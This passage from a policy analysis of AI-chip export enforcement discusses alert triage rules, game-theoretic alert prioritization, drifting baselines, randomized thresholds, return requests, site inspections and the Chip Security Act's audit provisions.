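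A report that nobody reads on arrival may still be useful later. US companies filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Only 11.7 percent of the investigations that the IRS's criminal division opened that year began with a filing from FinCEN's database, which also holds reports of large cash transactions. But 88.6 percent of the division's new cases had at least one filing linked to the main suspect. BIS could get the same benefit from a searchable archive of chip alerts if each alert recorded the chip's serial number, owner and seller. If an informant later named a reseller, investigators could look up every silent chip that the reseller had handled, including those whose alerts they hadn't had time to open.

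## How rules for sorting alerts create places to hide

A searchable archive is useful once investigators have a name to look up. Until then, they have more alerts than they have time to check, so an agency will want rules for dropping or ranking them. Each rule treats some kinds of alert as probably innocent, so investigators are less likely to question a smuggler whose diversion raises one of those alerts.

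Computer security teams already depend on rules for sorting alerts. *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, by Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, describes US Air Force networks that generate millions of alerts a day. Automatic screening removes most, but thousands remain for a small team of analysts. The paper also cites the 2013 attack on the retailer Target, in which detection systems raised alarms that staff missed among all the others.

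### Five ways to shorten the queue

The simplest rule is a higher alarm threshold. In the illustrative fleet of 100,000 chips with independent failures, suppose the enforcer raises the threshold for the monthly total so that 1 percent of lawful months cross it instead of 5 percent. False alarms fall from one every 20 months to one every 100. The probability of detecting 50 diverted chips also falls, from 0.48 to 0.23, while a diversion of 150 chips would still raise an alarm 99 percent of the time. The higher threshold therefore weakens detection almost entirely for small diversions.

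A grace period gives a silent chip time to reply before the system raises an alert. In the illustrative fleet, a 90-day grace period would cut 1,000 alerts a month to about 50, but a shell company could disappear before its first alert. A shorter period for new companies and small resellers would catch some of these cases without bringing back most of the false alarms. If the clock restarts whenever a chip replies, investigators also miss repeated shorter absences. The system should therefore add up each chip's silent days over the year.

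An agency could also close the most common types of alert automatically. If outages cause three-quarters of all alerts, closing every alert marked "outage" would remove three-quarters of the work, but it would also close the alert for any diverted chip whose owner reports an outage. A safer rule would close an alert only when the chip replies again from its registered site. This rule relies on the chip's authenticated reply instead of the owner's explanation, and it would save nearly as much work because most outages are short.

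Trusted-owner lists exempt companies with good records. Suppose chips owned by ten large cloud companies trigger 80 percent of the alerts. Exempting those companies would let investigators check everyone else's alerts five times as often, but alerts caused by employee theft or a secret resale at the ten companies would go unexamined. A good reputation is weak protection against this, since prosecutors in the Super Micro case charged a cofounder of the company. Smugglers would also have a reason to buy chips through a listed company. Investigators could still save much of the time by checking listed companies less often instead of exempting them.

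Under a strict priority order, investigators start with the type of alert that could hide the most chips and work down the list until their time runs out. This deletes no alerts and puts effort where a single discovery is worth most. But if the same types always fall below the cutoff, nobody ever examines them. In an example from Schlenker and colleagues, analysts check only their organization's most valuable systems, so an attacker who learns this can avoid detection indefinitely by staying on the less valuable ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that earlier reviews also found ranking by severity alone inadequate.

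Measures of noise can make all five rules look better than they are. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) compares three automated methods by the share of harmless alerts they pass on to analysts, which was zero, 0.7 percent and 4.1 percent. A system that passed on nothing would also score zero, so an agency choosing a method needs to know the share of real attacks it passes on too.

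### A game with two types of alert

Researchers study these choices with alert-prioritization games. A defender has a limited budget for investigations, and innocent alerts arrive at random. An attacker who knows how the defender divides the budget picks the type of alert that offers the most gain for the least scrutiny.

Suppose an enforcer receives 300 outage alerts and 100 relocation alerts and has time to investigate 100 of them. One alert belongs to a smuggler, who chooses its type. If nobody investigates it, a false outage hides 60 chips and a false relocation hides 100. Investigating the smuggler's alert always recovers the chips.

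Let p be the share of outage alerts that the enforcer examines and q the share of relocation alerts. The smuggler expects to keep 60 × (1 − p) chips with a false outage and 100 × (1 − q) with a false relocation, and chooses the option that keeps more. The budget constraint is 300p + 100q = 100.

| Enforcer's plan (illustrative) | Chips lost to a false outage | Chips lost to a false relocation | Loss if the smuggler knows the plan |
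|---|---|---|---|
| Examine all relocations | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Examine 25% of each type | 45 | 75 | 75 |
| Examine one-sixth of outages and half of relocations | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A strict priority order that examines every relocation wastes most of the budget. Forty relocation checks would be enough to reduce the smuggler's expected gain from a false relocation to 60 chips, the same as from a false outage. The other 60 checks don't reduce the smuggler's gain any further, because the smuggler would switch to false outages. Examining a quarter of each type checks too few relocations, which are the more valuable disguise.

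The best plan makes the two disguises equally attractive to the smuggler. Setting 60 × (1 − p) equal to 100 × (1 − q) and using the whole budget gives p = 1/6 and q = 1/2, or 50 checks of each type. Moving one check from relocations to outages would raise the smuggler's best expected gain from 50 chips to 51, through a false relocation, and moving one the other way would raise it to 50.2, through a false outage.

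In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own plan alone. The smuggler gains 50 chips from either disguise but can't always use the same one. If the smuggler always used false outages, the enforcer could use all 100 checks on them and cut the loss to 40. The smuggler therefore needs a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with set probabilities, here a false outage five times out of six. A check of either type then recovers one-sixth of a chip on average, so the enforcer has no reason to shift checks from one type to the other.

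Even under this plan, the smuggler tries to take about 67 chips on average and keeps 50 of them. The detection probability, meaning the chance that an investigator examines the smuggler's alert, is only 22 percent. Examining a quarter of each type of alert would raise it to 25 percent, but the enforcer would lose 50 percent more chips because the smuggler would use the disguise that hides more chips. An agency that judged itself by the number of smugglers caught would therefore choose the plan with the larger loss.

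Hiring more investigators reduces the loss only slowly. Under the best plan, every six additional investigations save one chip, so cutting the loss from 50 chips to 25 would take 250 investigations instead of 100.

### From fixed orders to flexible plans

Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*, introduced the first such model with an attacker who adapts to the defender's priorities. The attacker's expected gain from an attack is:

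(1 − detection probability) × value of the attack − cost of the attack

The detection probability here is the chance that investigators reach at least one alert that the attack raises. The defender must finish one type of alert before starting the next, but can choose the order at random.

Laszka and colleagues tested the model on records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where a monitoring system raised 863,989 alerts in five weekdays. An alert might mean that an employee had opened the file of a coworker, a neighbor or someone with the same surname. The patient a snooping employee chooses determines which alerts go off. Of 12 patients in the test, one would have set off only the neighbor alert, and five would have set off both the surname and coworker alerts.

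Finding the best random mix of orders becomes very slow as the number of alert types grows. With seven types in randomly generated games, an exact solution took more than nine minutes on average, while a shortcut took under 17 seconds and produced a solution almost as good. The calculation would be easy for a chip-tracking system with a handful of alert types.

Schlenker and colleagues, also in 2017, let the defender divide time among the alert types instead of finishing one before starting another, and allowed for analysts who differ in speed and skill. They compared plans on 30 randomly generated games in which the defender lost between 1 and 10 points for an undetected attack. With four alert types, the average loss was 7.52 points under the game-based plan, 9.09 when analysts took the highest priorities first, and 9.65 when they chose at random. The game-based plan cut the loss by 17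 percent compared with strict priorities, but the defender still lost a lot. The researchers assumed that both sides know in advance how many false alerts will arrive.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, dropped that assumption and capped the time spent on each alert type, so that a surge in one type, whether from an accident or from decoys, cannot use up the whole budget. In one small test, four alert types produced 19 alerts on average, and the auditor had time to check ten. The best plan never checked more than three alerts of any type. It also put the type that was least valuable to an attacker first 47 percent of the time, which no strict priority order would do.

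In Yan and colleagues' model, attackers can also decide not to attack, because they are penalized if caught. In a second set of hospital data, with about 420 alerts a day, 90 investigations were enough to deter every potential attacker in the test from snooping. Auditing the most damaging alert types first did very poorly because attackers could predict it. Deterring every attacker depends on the penalty, which was set at 15 against gains of 10 to 27. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these values are ad hoc.

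In the two-type chip example, if being caught cost the smuggler the equivalent of about 207 chips, or $6.2 million at an illustrative $30,000 each, the enforcer could make both disguises unprofitable with the same 100 investigations, about 67 of outages and 33 of relocations. But a shell company that has disappeared pays no penalty, so a penalty would mainly deter owners with a business to lose.

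### Experiments on network attacks and card fraud

Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, gave the defender much more freedom. Their defender sees how many alerts of each type have arrived before deciding what to investigate, and the game continues over many periods. The attacker sees the waiting alerts, the past investigations and the defender's policy, though not the defender's next random choice. There are far too many possible plans to compare, so the researchers built up a list:

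1. They started with a few simple plans for each side and calculated the equilibrium among them.
2. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error, to find each side's best response to the other's current mix of plans.
3. They added the two responses to the list and calculated the equilibrium again.
4. They stopped when neither side could find an appreciably better response, which took fewer than 15 rounds.

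Their first experiment ran Suricata, an open-source program that raises alerts about suspicious traffic, on recorded network traffic that contained real attacks. They multiplied the innocent alerts by 100 to imitate a larger network, which gave about 91,800 alerts every half hour, of which the defender could investigate between 500 and 1,500. The learned policy did about 50 percent better than dividing the investigations evenly among alert types, which in turn did much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities.

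The built-in priorities failed because the two top-priority alert types in the experiment produced about 48,100 innocent alerts every half hour. A defender with 1,000 investigations would never have finished those and moved on to lower-priority alerts. Four of the seven attacks raised only lower-priority alerts, so an attacker could have used any of them without risk. One of the four exploited Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in encryption software.

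Tong and colleagues did keep one fixed rule. Three of Suricata's ten alert types never came from innocent traffic, so the defender always investigated those. A chip-tracking system could have similar alert types. If a chip registered in Malaysia replied to a server in Beijing within 4 milliseconds, the chip could not be in Malaysia, and no outage or slow network would explain the reply.

The second experiment used a public dataset of 284,807 credit card transactions. About 96 innocent alerts arrived every half hour, and the defender could investigate 10 to 30. The learned policy typically beat the alternatives by at least 25 percent. The earlier methods of Laszka and colleagues and of Yan and colleagues sometimes did worse than dividing investigations evenly, because they optimize for one period at a time while the attacker adapts from one period to the next.

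*SAC-AP* (Chavali, Gupta and Saxena, 2022) used a different learning algorithm on the same two datasets and reduced the defender's losses by a further 3 to 30 percent. In the network experiment, the improvement was 21 percent with 500 investigations but less than 5 percent with 1,500, so the new algorithm helped more when fewer investigations were possible. These percentages would not apply to chips, where alerts are fewer and investigations take far longer. The failure of predictable priorities is more likely to apply, because it appears in the hospital data, the network data and the two-type example.

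### How much a smuggler knows

All these models assume that the attacker knows the defender's policy. Laszka and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A newer model, *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024), still lets the attacker see everything the defender can see, as well as the defender's past actions.

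The assumption that smugglers can observe how alerts are sorted is partly right for chip tracking. They could read any grace period or reporting threshold in a published Commerce rule, and trusted owners would probably notice that nobody questioned them. Smugglers would find it harder to observe how BIS divides its investigators' time, since each sees only a few cases, though some may still try to find out.

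Tong and colleagues argue that it is safe to assume a fully informed attacker, because a less informed one can only help the defender. In the two-type example, the equilibrium plan limits the average loss to 50 chips whatever the smuggler knows. But it still loses 50 chips to a smuggler who knows nothing and picks the disguise that hides the most chips. Examining every relocation would lose none to that smuggler and 60 to a fully informed one. The equilibrium plan is therefore better only if the chance that the smuggler knows the plan is above five in six.

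A compromise of 80 relocation checks and 20 outage checks does well in both cases: the enforcer loses 56 chips to an informed smuggler and 20 to an ignorant one. An enforcer who isn't sure what smugglers know could reasonably start with that split and move toward the equilibrium if false outages became more common.

The fraud experiment had a similar result. When the attacker simply went for the most valuable frauds, the method of Yan and colleagues beat the learned policy by 8 percent with a small defense budget and by 13 percent with a large one. But with the large budget, a more careful attacker could make that method perform nearly 18 percent worse.

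Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, tested the assumption. They trained software to defend simulated networks of 50 computers against ransomware, with false alerts mixed in. One defender trained against attackers that could see everything it saw, and the other trained against attackers that could see only the computers they controlled and the neighboring ones. The first defender did worse on average. Restoring computers, the most expensive response, made up 42 percent of its actions, compared with 33 percent for the other defender. Galinkin and colleagues conclude that overestimating the attacker leads defenders to overreact to false alerts.

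Part of that loss may come from the training method. The pessimistic defender learned to limit its losses instead of looking for ways to win, and longer training made it worse. An exact solution to a game like the two-type example would avoid this problem but still give up gains against ignorant smugglers. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) uses a more realistic model, in which the players can be wrong about the game they are playing. Nobody appears to have measured what chip smugglers know about enforcement priorities. Interviewing defendants who plead guilty would be one way to find out.

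### When the normal level drifts

An enforcer also needs to know how many alerts are normal, and many systems learn this from recent data. Suppose, for illustration, that an owner has 3,000 innocent anomalies a quarter, and a rule flags any quarter that is more than 10 percent above the previous one. The owner then diverts a few more chips each quarter, so that the total rises by 5 percent each time. Ignoring random variation, the figures are:

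| Quarter (illustrative) | Total anomalies | Diverted chips | Rise over previous quarter | Rise over original level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,150 | 150 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 3,308 | 308 | 5% | 10.25% |
| 4 | 3,647 | 647 | 5% | 22% |
| 8 | 4,432 | 1,432 | 5% | 48% |

The rule never flags this owner, who has diverted about 6,080 chips by the end of the second year, because each quarter's diversion becomes part of the normal level for the next. If the enforcer had kept comparing the totals with the original 3,000, it would have flagged the owner in the second quarter, after about 460 diverted chips.

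Computer scientists call this kind of attack frog-boiling, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly warming. *A Survey on Secure and Private Federated Learning Using Blockchain* (2023) defines it as disruption that always stays within the threshold for rejection. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) distinguishes between contaminating a detector's training data to cause many false alarms and contaminating it to make the detector miss a later attack. Gradual diversion would have the second effect.

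The games have the same weakness, because their defenders learn the normal number of false alerts from old records. Tong and colleagues consider any undetected attacks in those records too rare to matter, and suggest more robust statistical methods if they are a concern. Yan and colleagues argue that manipulating the records wouldn't be worth it for an attacker. Both arguments are reasonable for hospitals, where violations are a tiny share of all alerts, but weaker for a chip owner like Megaspeed. If even part of the gap between its imports and Nvidia's count was diversion, which the company denies, its old records would be a poor guide to the normal number of false alerts.

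*REFINE* (2026), from researchers at Baidu and East China Normal University, describes a system that keeps revising its triage rules based on analysts' decisions, because fixed rules fall out of step with an organization's changing priorities. In chip tracking, this updating becomes dangerous if a rule closes outage alerts unexamined and the system records them as innocent, because the next version will learn that such alerts are safe to close. The records should therefore distinguish "found innocent" from "closed without a check", and the system should learn only from the former.

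Comparing every quarter with a fixed reference period solves the problem of gradual diversion but creates others. If the owner's fleet grew lawfully by 5 percent a quarter, innocent anomalies would grow at about the same rate, and the owner would trigger an alarm in the second quarter and every quarter after that. Counting anomalies per thousand chips would correct for growth, but not for aging chips or a change of model. Error rates at Delta differed so much between A100s and H100s that a reference period from before an upgrade could be useless after it.

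An outdated reference can also be too high. Suppose the owner replaces the old chips with models that fail half as often, so innocent anomalies fall from 3,000 a quarter to 1,500. If the enforcer keeps the old reference, the alarm threshold stays at 3,300, and 1,800 chips could disappear in a quarter without triggering the alarm.

The enforcer could compare alerts with both a recent reference, to catch sudden changes, and a fixed one, to catch gradual changes, though each comparison would need a somewhat higher threshold. The fixed reference should change only for a reason that someone outside the company can confirm, such as a manufacturer's record that it delivered a new model. An inspector should also count the chips before the new reference takes effect, so that chips already missing do not become part of the normal level. Between counts, a list of missing serial numbers would provide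 a further check, because resetting the normal level doesn't remove chips from the list.

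## Random thresholds, random checks and follow-up inspections

A smuggler can plan around any rule for sorting alerts if its outcome is predictable. An enforcer can respond by randomizing part of the decision, such as how large an anomaly has to be before anyone investigates it, or which chips an inspector asks to see.

### A secret threshold for missing plutonium

Siri, Ruderman and Dresher (1978), in *The Application of Game Theory to Nuclear Material Accounting*, worked out for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, what a random alarm threshold would do at a small plutonium fuel plant. The plant processed 864 kilograms a year and took an inventory every two months. The standard deviation of its MUF, σ, was 0.3 kilograms. The researchers assumed that 3 kilograms, or 10σ, was enough to make a credible threat. Their game has three moves:

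1. A diverter takes between 0 and 3 kilograms.
2. The inventory shows a MUF equal to the amount taken plus a random measurement error.
3. The defender, meaning the NRC and the plant's managers together, decides whether to raise an alarm and estimates how much is gone. An alarm shuts the plant for a special inventory, and the estimate determines how hard the defender searches.

The defender tries to minimize a penalty. After an alarm it is:

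penalty = inventory cost + c × y + x − b × min(x, y) + e × |y − x|

Here x is the amount taken and y is the defender's estimate. The terms after the inventory cost are the cost of the search, the value of the lost plutonium, the benefit of recovering it, and a penalty for estimating the wrong amount. Every term is in units of σ, which is $3,000 worth of plutonium. The inventory costs 1.67, and c, b and e are 0.167, 100 and 50. Without an alarm there is no inventory cost, and the search both costs and recovers about a tenth as much.

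The researchers solved the game for a range of fixed thresholds that the diverter knows, and then for a threshold the defender picks at random. At the time, the NRC's guideline was to shut down a plant when MUF passed 4σ.

| Alarm threshold | False-alarm rate (share of lawful two-month periods) | Chance of no diversion | Expected diversion | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 50% | 0.04 | 57 g | 74.2σ |
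| Fixed at 1σ | 16% | 0.27 | 391 g | 35.5σ |
| Fixed at 1.91σ (the best) | 2.8% | 0.37 | 539 g | 24.8σ |
| Fixed at 4σ | under 0.1% | 0.44 | 750 g | 49.3σ |
| Random | 8.8% as reported | 0.62 | 131 g | 12.2σ |

The random threshold cut expected diversion by three-quarters and the penalty by half, compared with the best fixed threshold. Against the fixed threshold of 1.91σ, or 573 grams, the diverter's best plan was to take 330 grams half the time, which usually would not set off the alarm. The random threshold ranged from −0.5σ to 4σ, so no amount was reliably safe for the diverter to take.

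The reported false-alarm rate looks too low. The random plan sets the threshold at zero 18.8 percent of the time. Half of all lawful readings are above zero, so that threshold alone causes false alarms in 9.4 percent of periods. The other thresholds that Siri and colleagues list bring the total to about 20 percent. The plant would then have more than one false alarm a year, instead of one every six years.

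### Why extra alarms don't explain the gain

The extra alarms alone don't explain why a random threshold does better. The best fixed threshold in the model was 1.91σ, and lowering it to 1σ would raise more alarms but increase the penalty from 24.8σ to 35.5σ.

The argument is less clear-cut when measured in grams, because lower fixed thresholds do reduce expected diversion. A threshold of zero even allows less expected diversion than the random one, but it causes false alarms in half of lawful periods. Comparing plans with the same false-alarm rate is fairer. Interpolating between the fixed thresholds in the table gives an expected diversion of roughly 340 grams at a false-alarm rate of 20 percent and 450 grams at 8.8 percent, both far higher than the random threshold's 131 grams.

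Some of the improvement, however, may come from matching the response to the evidence, which an enforcer could do without keeping anything secret. In the random plan, the defender varies the response along with the threshold. A low threshold goes with an estimate of only 150 grams, and the highest thresholds go with a search for the full 3 kilograms. With the best fixed threshold, every alarm leads to the same estimate of 975 grams, so each false alarm costs about 165σ, or nearly $500,000. Almost all of that is the charge for a wrong estimate, since the inventory costs only $5,000.

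The random threshold barely improves detection. If only alarms in periods with real diversion count, the detection probability calculated from Siri and colleagues' tables is about 0.41, compared with 0.37 for the best fixed threshold. They report 0.75 and 0.38, but they appear to have divided the chance of any alarm by the chance of diversion, which counts false alarms as successes. Nearly all the benefit of the random threshold comes from the diverter taking less.

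The diverter's motives are therefore crucial, and the model's assumptions about them don't fit a chip smuggler. The diverter in the game wants only to increase the defender's penalty and does not fear being caught. Taking nothing can increase that penalty, because a false alarm also hurts the defender. A smuggler wants chips, so the 0.62 chance of no diversion is poor evidence of how many smugglers a random threshold would deter.

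Siri and colleagues called the study a first step. They examined one plant in detail, and several of their cost figures were judgments about what society would value. They varied those figures tenfold in each direction for the fixed threshold but had not finished doing so for the random one. In the study, the diverter could not falsify the accounts.

The basic idea carries over to chips. Suppose BIS visits any site that claims more than 30 chip failures above its expected number in a year. An owner who knows the rule can hide 29 diverted chips behind false repair claims every year and never get a visit. If BIS instead draws the threshold at random each year from between 10 and 50, the same 29 claims lead to a visit about 48 percent of the time, with a 96 percent chance of at least one visit in five years. A lawful site with 15 extra failures would also get a visit in one year out of eight.

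### Predictable rules for lawful owners

The owner of that lawful site could object, because a neighbor with the same number of failures might get no visit and neither company would know in advance what would trigger an inspection. The owner would also find it hard to tell whether the site was chosen at random or because an official held a grudge. Siri and colleagues left the legal consequences of a variable threshold for others to investigate.

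Much of the objection disappears if chance decides only who gets a closer look. Commerce could publish what owners must report, how soon, and what happens if they don't, and apply those rules equally to everyone. Similarly, drivers know the speed limit without knowing where the police will be. Random selection becomes harder to defend as the check becomes more burdensome. A half-day visit is easy to justify on a random draw, but suspending all chip shipments to a company would require evidence.

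Siri and colleagues suggest that the NRC could either choose a threshold before the inventory and keep it secret, or decide after seeing the result. They prefer the later decision because a diverter can't steal a threshold that hasn't been chosen yet. But an official who already knows the result can more easily single out a particular owner and claim the choice was random. A recorded random draw, with published probabilities that a court could check afterward, would reduce that risk without revealing the outcome to smugglers in advance.

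### Checking chips that raised no alert

A random threshold works only if there is an anomaly to detect, and someone who falsifies a chip's replies may never cause one. An enforcer can look for such cases by checking chips at random, whether or not they have triggered an alert. This corresponds to the nuclear inspectors' remeasurement test, which catches false records that make the books balance.

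The arithmetic is short. If a share d of registered chips is missing, one chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − d. The chance that n chips are all present is (1 − d)ⁿ, so:

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If 1 percent of chips are missing, 300 random checks have a 0.95 probability of finding at least one. When the missing share, d, is small, reaching that probability takes about 3/d checks.

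| Share of chips missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% (50 chips in 100,000) | 5,990 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet, as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample. Three hundred checks work about as well for 10 million chips as for 100,000. But 1 percent of 10 million is 100,000 chips, so a very large smuggling operation could go undiscovered even after a clean result.

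Random checks find small diversions slowly. In the illustrative fleet, 50 of the 1,050 silent chips are diverted, so inspectors who pick silent chips at random need an average of 21 checks to find each diverted one. Picking from all 100,000 chips would raise that average to 2,000. An enforcer who wants to recover as many diverted chips as possible should therefore spend most of the budget on alerts.

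Random checks let inspectors measure how much the alerts miss. If inspectors checked 3,000 chips and found 30 missing, they could estimate that between about 0.7 and 1.4 percent of the fleet was gone, then see how many of the 30 had ever raised an alert. No other method gives a figure like that. Without one, Epoch AI had to base its detection probability largely on other kinds of crime.

The formula assumes that every check gives the right answer. If an inspector recognizes only half of the replicas and other substitutes, the chance of success with 300 checks falls from 0.95 to 0.78, and raising it back to 0.95 takes about 600 checks. Random checks also produce false alarms. If 2 percent of lawful chips fail a check because a courier is late or a clerk has mistyped a serial number, 300 checks would produce about six false alarms alongside three real ones.

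It also assumes that inspectors pick each chip separately, which becomes expensive if they have to travel. Suppose the illustrative fleet is spread over 50 sites of 2,000 chips, and all 1,000 missing chips come from one site. An inspector who saves on travel by checking 30 chips at each of 10 random sites makes 300 checks, but has only a 20 percent chance of visiting that site. The inspector would do better to visit more sites and check fewer chips at each. Half the chips at the affected site are missing, so six checks there would find at least one missing with probability 0.98.

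### Return requests

Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, which avoid the travel problem. BIS or an accredited auditor would draw serial numbers from a registry, and owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chips to a US embassy or similar office. The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. A late or missing chip, or one with signs of tampering, would lead to an investigation or a visit. Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

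They expect the burden on owners to be small, because data centers already replace broken chips. But the burden depends on the size of the fleet. In a fleet of 100,000 chips with Delta's failure rate, 300 requests a year would add two-thirds to the 450 replacements owners already make. In a fleet of a million, the same 300 would add only a fifteenth. Removing one GPU may also mean shutting down all four or eight in its server.

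To limit the disruption, BIS could lend owners replacement chips from a reserve. If 300 chips a year are each away for two weeks, about a dozen are out of their servers at any time. Twelve spares at an illustrative $30,000 each would cost $360,000, though BIS would need more to cover different models. The offices that receive the chips would also need secure storage and trained staff, which Avellar and Grunewald call a meaningful administrative investment.

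The receiving offices would have to watch for replicas, swapped serial numbers, and chips that arrive on time but were sent from somewhere they should not have been. Because of this last risk, Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS. Testing each chip's cryptographic key would address the risk of replicas, but every receiving office would need a compatible server and someone who knows how to use it.

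The registry is a harder problem because an inspector can't request a serial number that isn't on it. Avellar and Grunewald concede that covering re-exports would require cooperation from foreign companies and governments, which BIS may not get. Chips that smugglers bought through several resellers are the most likely to be missing.

### Unannounced visits and directed video

A visit lets inspectors see a whole site instead of a single chip. Avellar and Grunewald rate visits as highly effective but too expensive for routine use, and would reserve them mainly for high-risk exports. BIS has not published a cost per visit. If each visit took two inspectors a week, including travel, at an illustrative $10,000 per inspector, 50 visits a year would cost $1 million.

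Asking a company for documents before an inspection warns it that a visit is coming. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company uploads its inventory, rack map and shipping records beforehand, along with the names of the people who will meet the inspectors. The names matter because a defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as someone else during the staged inspection. BIS could preserve surprise by requiring owners to keep all this information up to date year-round, so that inspectors can open it on the morning they arrive.

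Video checks cost less because nobody has to travel. In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the data center while an auditor decides where to go. The auditor might ask to see a certain rack, have a server opened, or have the employee hold up a code the auditor has just made up. These unscripted requests are meant to keep the employee from passing off a recording as live video. They may not stop software that generates a false video feed as the auditor watches. Avellar and Grunewald take this threat seriously and propose that the camera sign its footage with the time and location, which would make forgery harder but not impossible.

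Fixed cameras can watch a site between checks. Avellar and Grunewald would place each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other's footage. They also describe a nuclear safeguards system that combines cameras with laser scanners, so a cheat would have to fool both at once. The IAEA's tamper-proof cameras are not sold commercially. Avellar and Grunewald rate video checks as moderately effective. Video seems better suited to ruling out an innocent mistake quickly than to clearing a company that investigators already suspect.

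All of these checks cover only declared chips and sites. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, IAEA inspections of declared facilities in Iraq failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons program. Afterward, the agency began to consider everything it knew about a country when planning inspections. For chips, this would mean using trade records, electricity use and tips from informants to look for undeclared data centers.

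### "Periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the main bill on chip tracking, does not clearly require any of these measures to be random. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination as a chip security mechanism. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that a company can move incriminating equipment if it knows when auditors are coming, and adds that nuclear inspectors use random inspections alongside scheduled ones.

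The complaint is partly fair. The word "periodic" neither requires nor rules out surprise, so Commerce could require unannounced audits on random dates or accept a visit every January. The clause also does not say who conducts the "audits or inventories," so an owner's count of its own chips might qualify. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the act, emphasizes that companies, not the government, would prove that their chips are where they should be. But a company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one, as prosecutors say happened in the Super Micro case.

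It is also unclear who would choose between audits and the other mechanisms. Rehman reads the bill as leaving the choice to Commerce, while the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says companies would decide. Under the March text, the Secretary of Commerce must require a mechanism that allows reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable". Both could be right, since a Commerce rule could let companies choose from an approved list.

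For random checks, a clause in section 6(c) may matter more than the word "periodic". According to Rehman, it would allow but not require Commerce to record where exported advanced chips are and who uses them. Without such a record, BIS would have nothing to draw a random sample from.

Congress has had little open discussion of such details. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that attaching the act to the annual defense bill is inhibiting debate on it. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that a senior House Republican released the bill's text of more than 4,000 pages on December 8. The wording from March could have changed in the negotiations, and even if it survived, whether audits come as a surprise will depend on the rule Commerce writes.

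### CSET's cost simulation

CSET tested whether physical inspections could replace pings in a companion study to its report on tracking methods. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. According to the summary on CSET's *export controls* page, the best approach would probably be a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections.

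The ten million scenarios all come from one model and share its assumptions, so their large number doesn't make them overwhelming evidence. CSET's summary does not list the input values or mention whether the model includes false alarms or smugglers who change their methods. Including either could make pings look worse, because false alarms use up investigators' time, and pings can't help find a diverted chip if the smuggler has learned to keep it from raising an alert.

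The illustrative fleet, where finding a diverted chip takes 21 checks with the help of alerts and 2,000 without, offers a rough test of how much either would matter:

- Four times as many innocent alerts would raise the 21 to 81.
- If smugglers adapted so well that only 10 of the 50 diverted chips raised an alert, inspectors would need 101 checks for each one they found.
- Random checks would become the better way to find chips only if fewer than about 1 percent of diverted chips raised an alert.

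At an illustrative $500 per check, finding one diverted chip costs about $10,500 with pings and $1 million without them, excluding the cost of running the landmark servers. The gap is wide enough that CSET's ranking would probably hold despite both complications, but the number of chips found is more sensitive to them. When only 10 of the 50 diverted chips raise an alert, the pings miss the other 40, however little they cost to run, and random checks are one of the few ways to learn that those chips exist. This is a good reason to keep the small number of inspections that CSET recommends, and to choose some of them at random instead of using them all to follow up alerts.

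### What BIS could handle

An enforcement agency has limited staff time for all these checks, and BIS already struggles with its duties. CSET's page describes a Bloomberg article on how staffing shortages and licensing bottlenecks at BIS could slow AI chip exports. The $450 million that the administration has requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027 has to cover every export control the agency administers, not just those on AI chips.

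The workload will depend heavily on the reporting rule. The 2025 version of the Chip Security Act required a report when a company had "credible information" that a chip had gone astray. The March 2026 text that Rehman quotes goes further and calls for a report whenever a mechanism fails "to confirm" that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Under that wording, a chip that went long enough without responding could trigger a report, even if nobody suspected smuggling.

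The following figures are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that 1 percent of chips raise an alert each month, 5 percent of those alerts last more than 90 days, and an investigator works 220 days a year. An ordinary alert takes one day to investigate, one that lasts more than 90 days takes three, and a returned chip takes half a day. A visit takes two inspectors five days each.

| Task for one year (illustrative) | Investigators for 100,000 chips | Investigators for 3 million chips |
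|---|---|---|
| Investigate every alert | 55 | 1,636 |
| Investigate only alerts older than 90 days | 8 | 245 |
| Make 300 random return requests | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Make 50 site visits | 2.3 | 2.3 |

If each investigator costs $250,000 a year, investigating every alert from 3 million chips would cost $409 million, almost as much as the whole budget request. Investigating only alerts older than 90 days would cut this to $61 million, and grouping alerts from the same outage would lower it further. BIS would probably need new money to afford that, and would still have to find and train 245 people.

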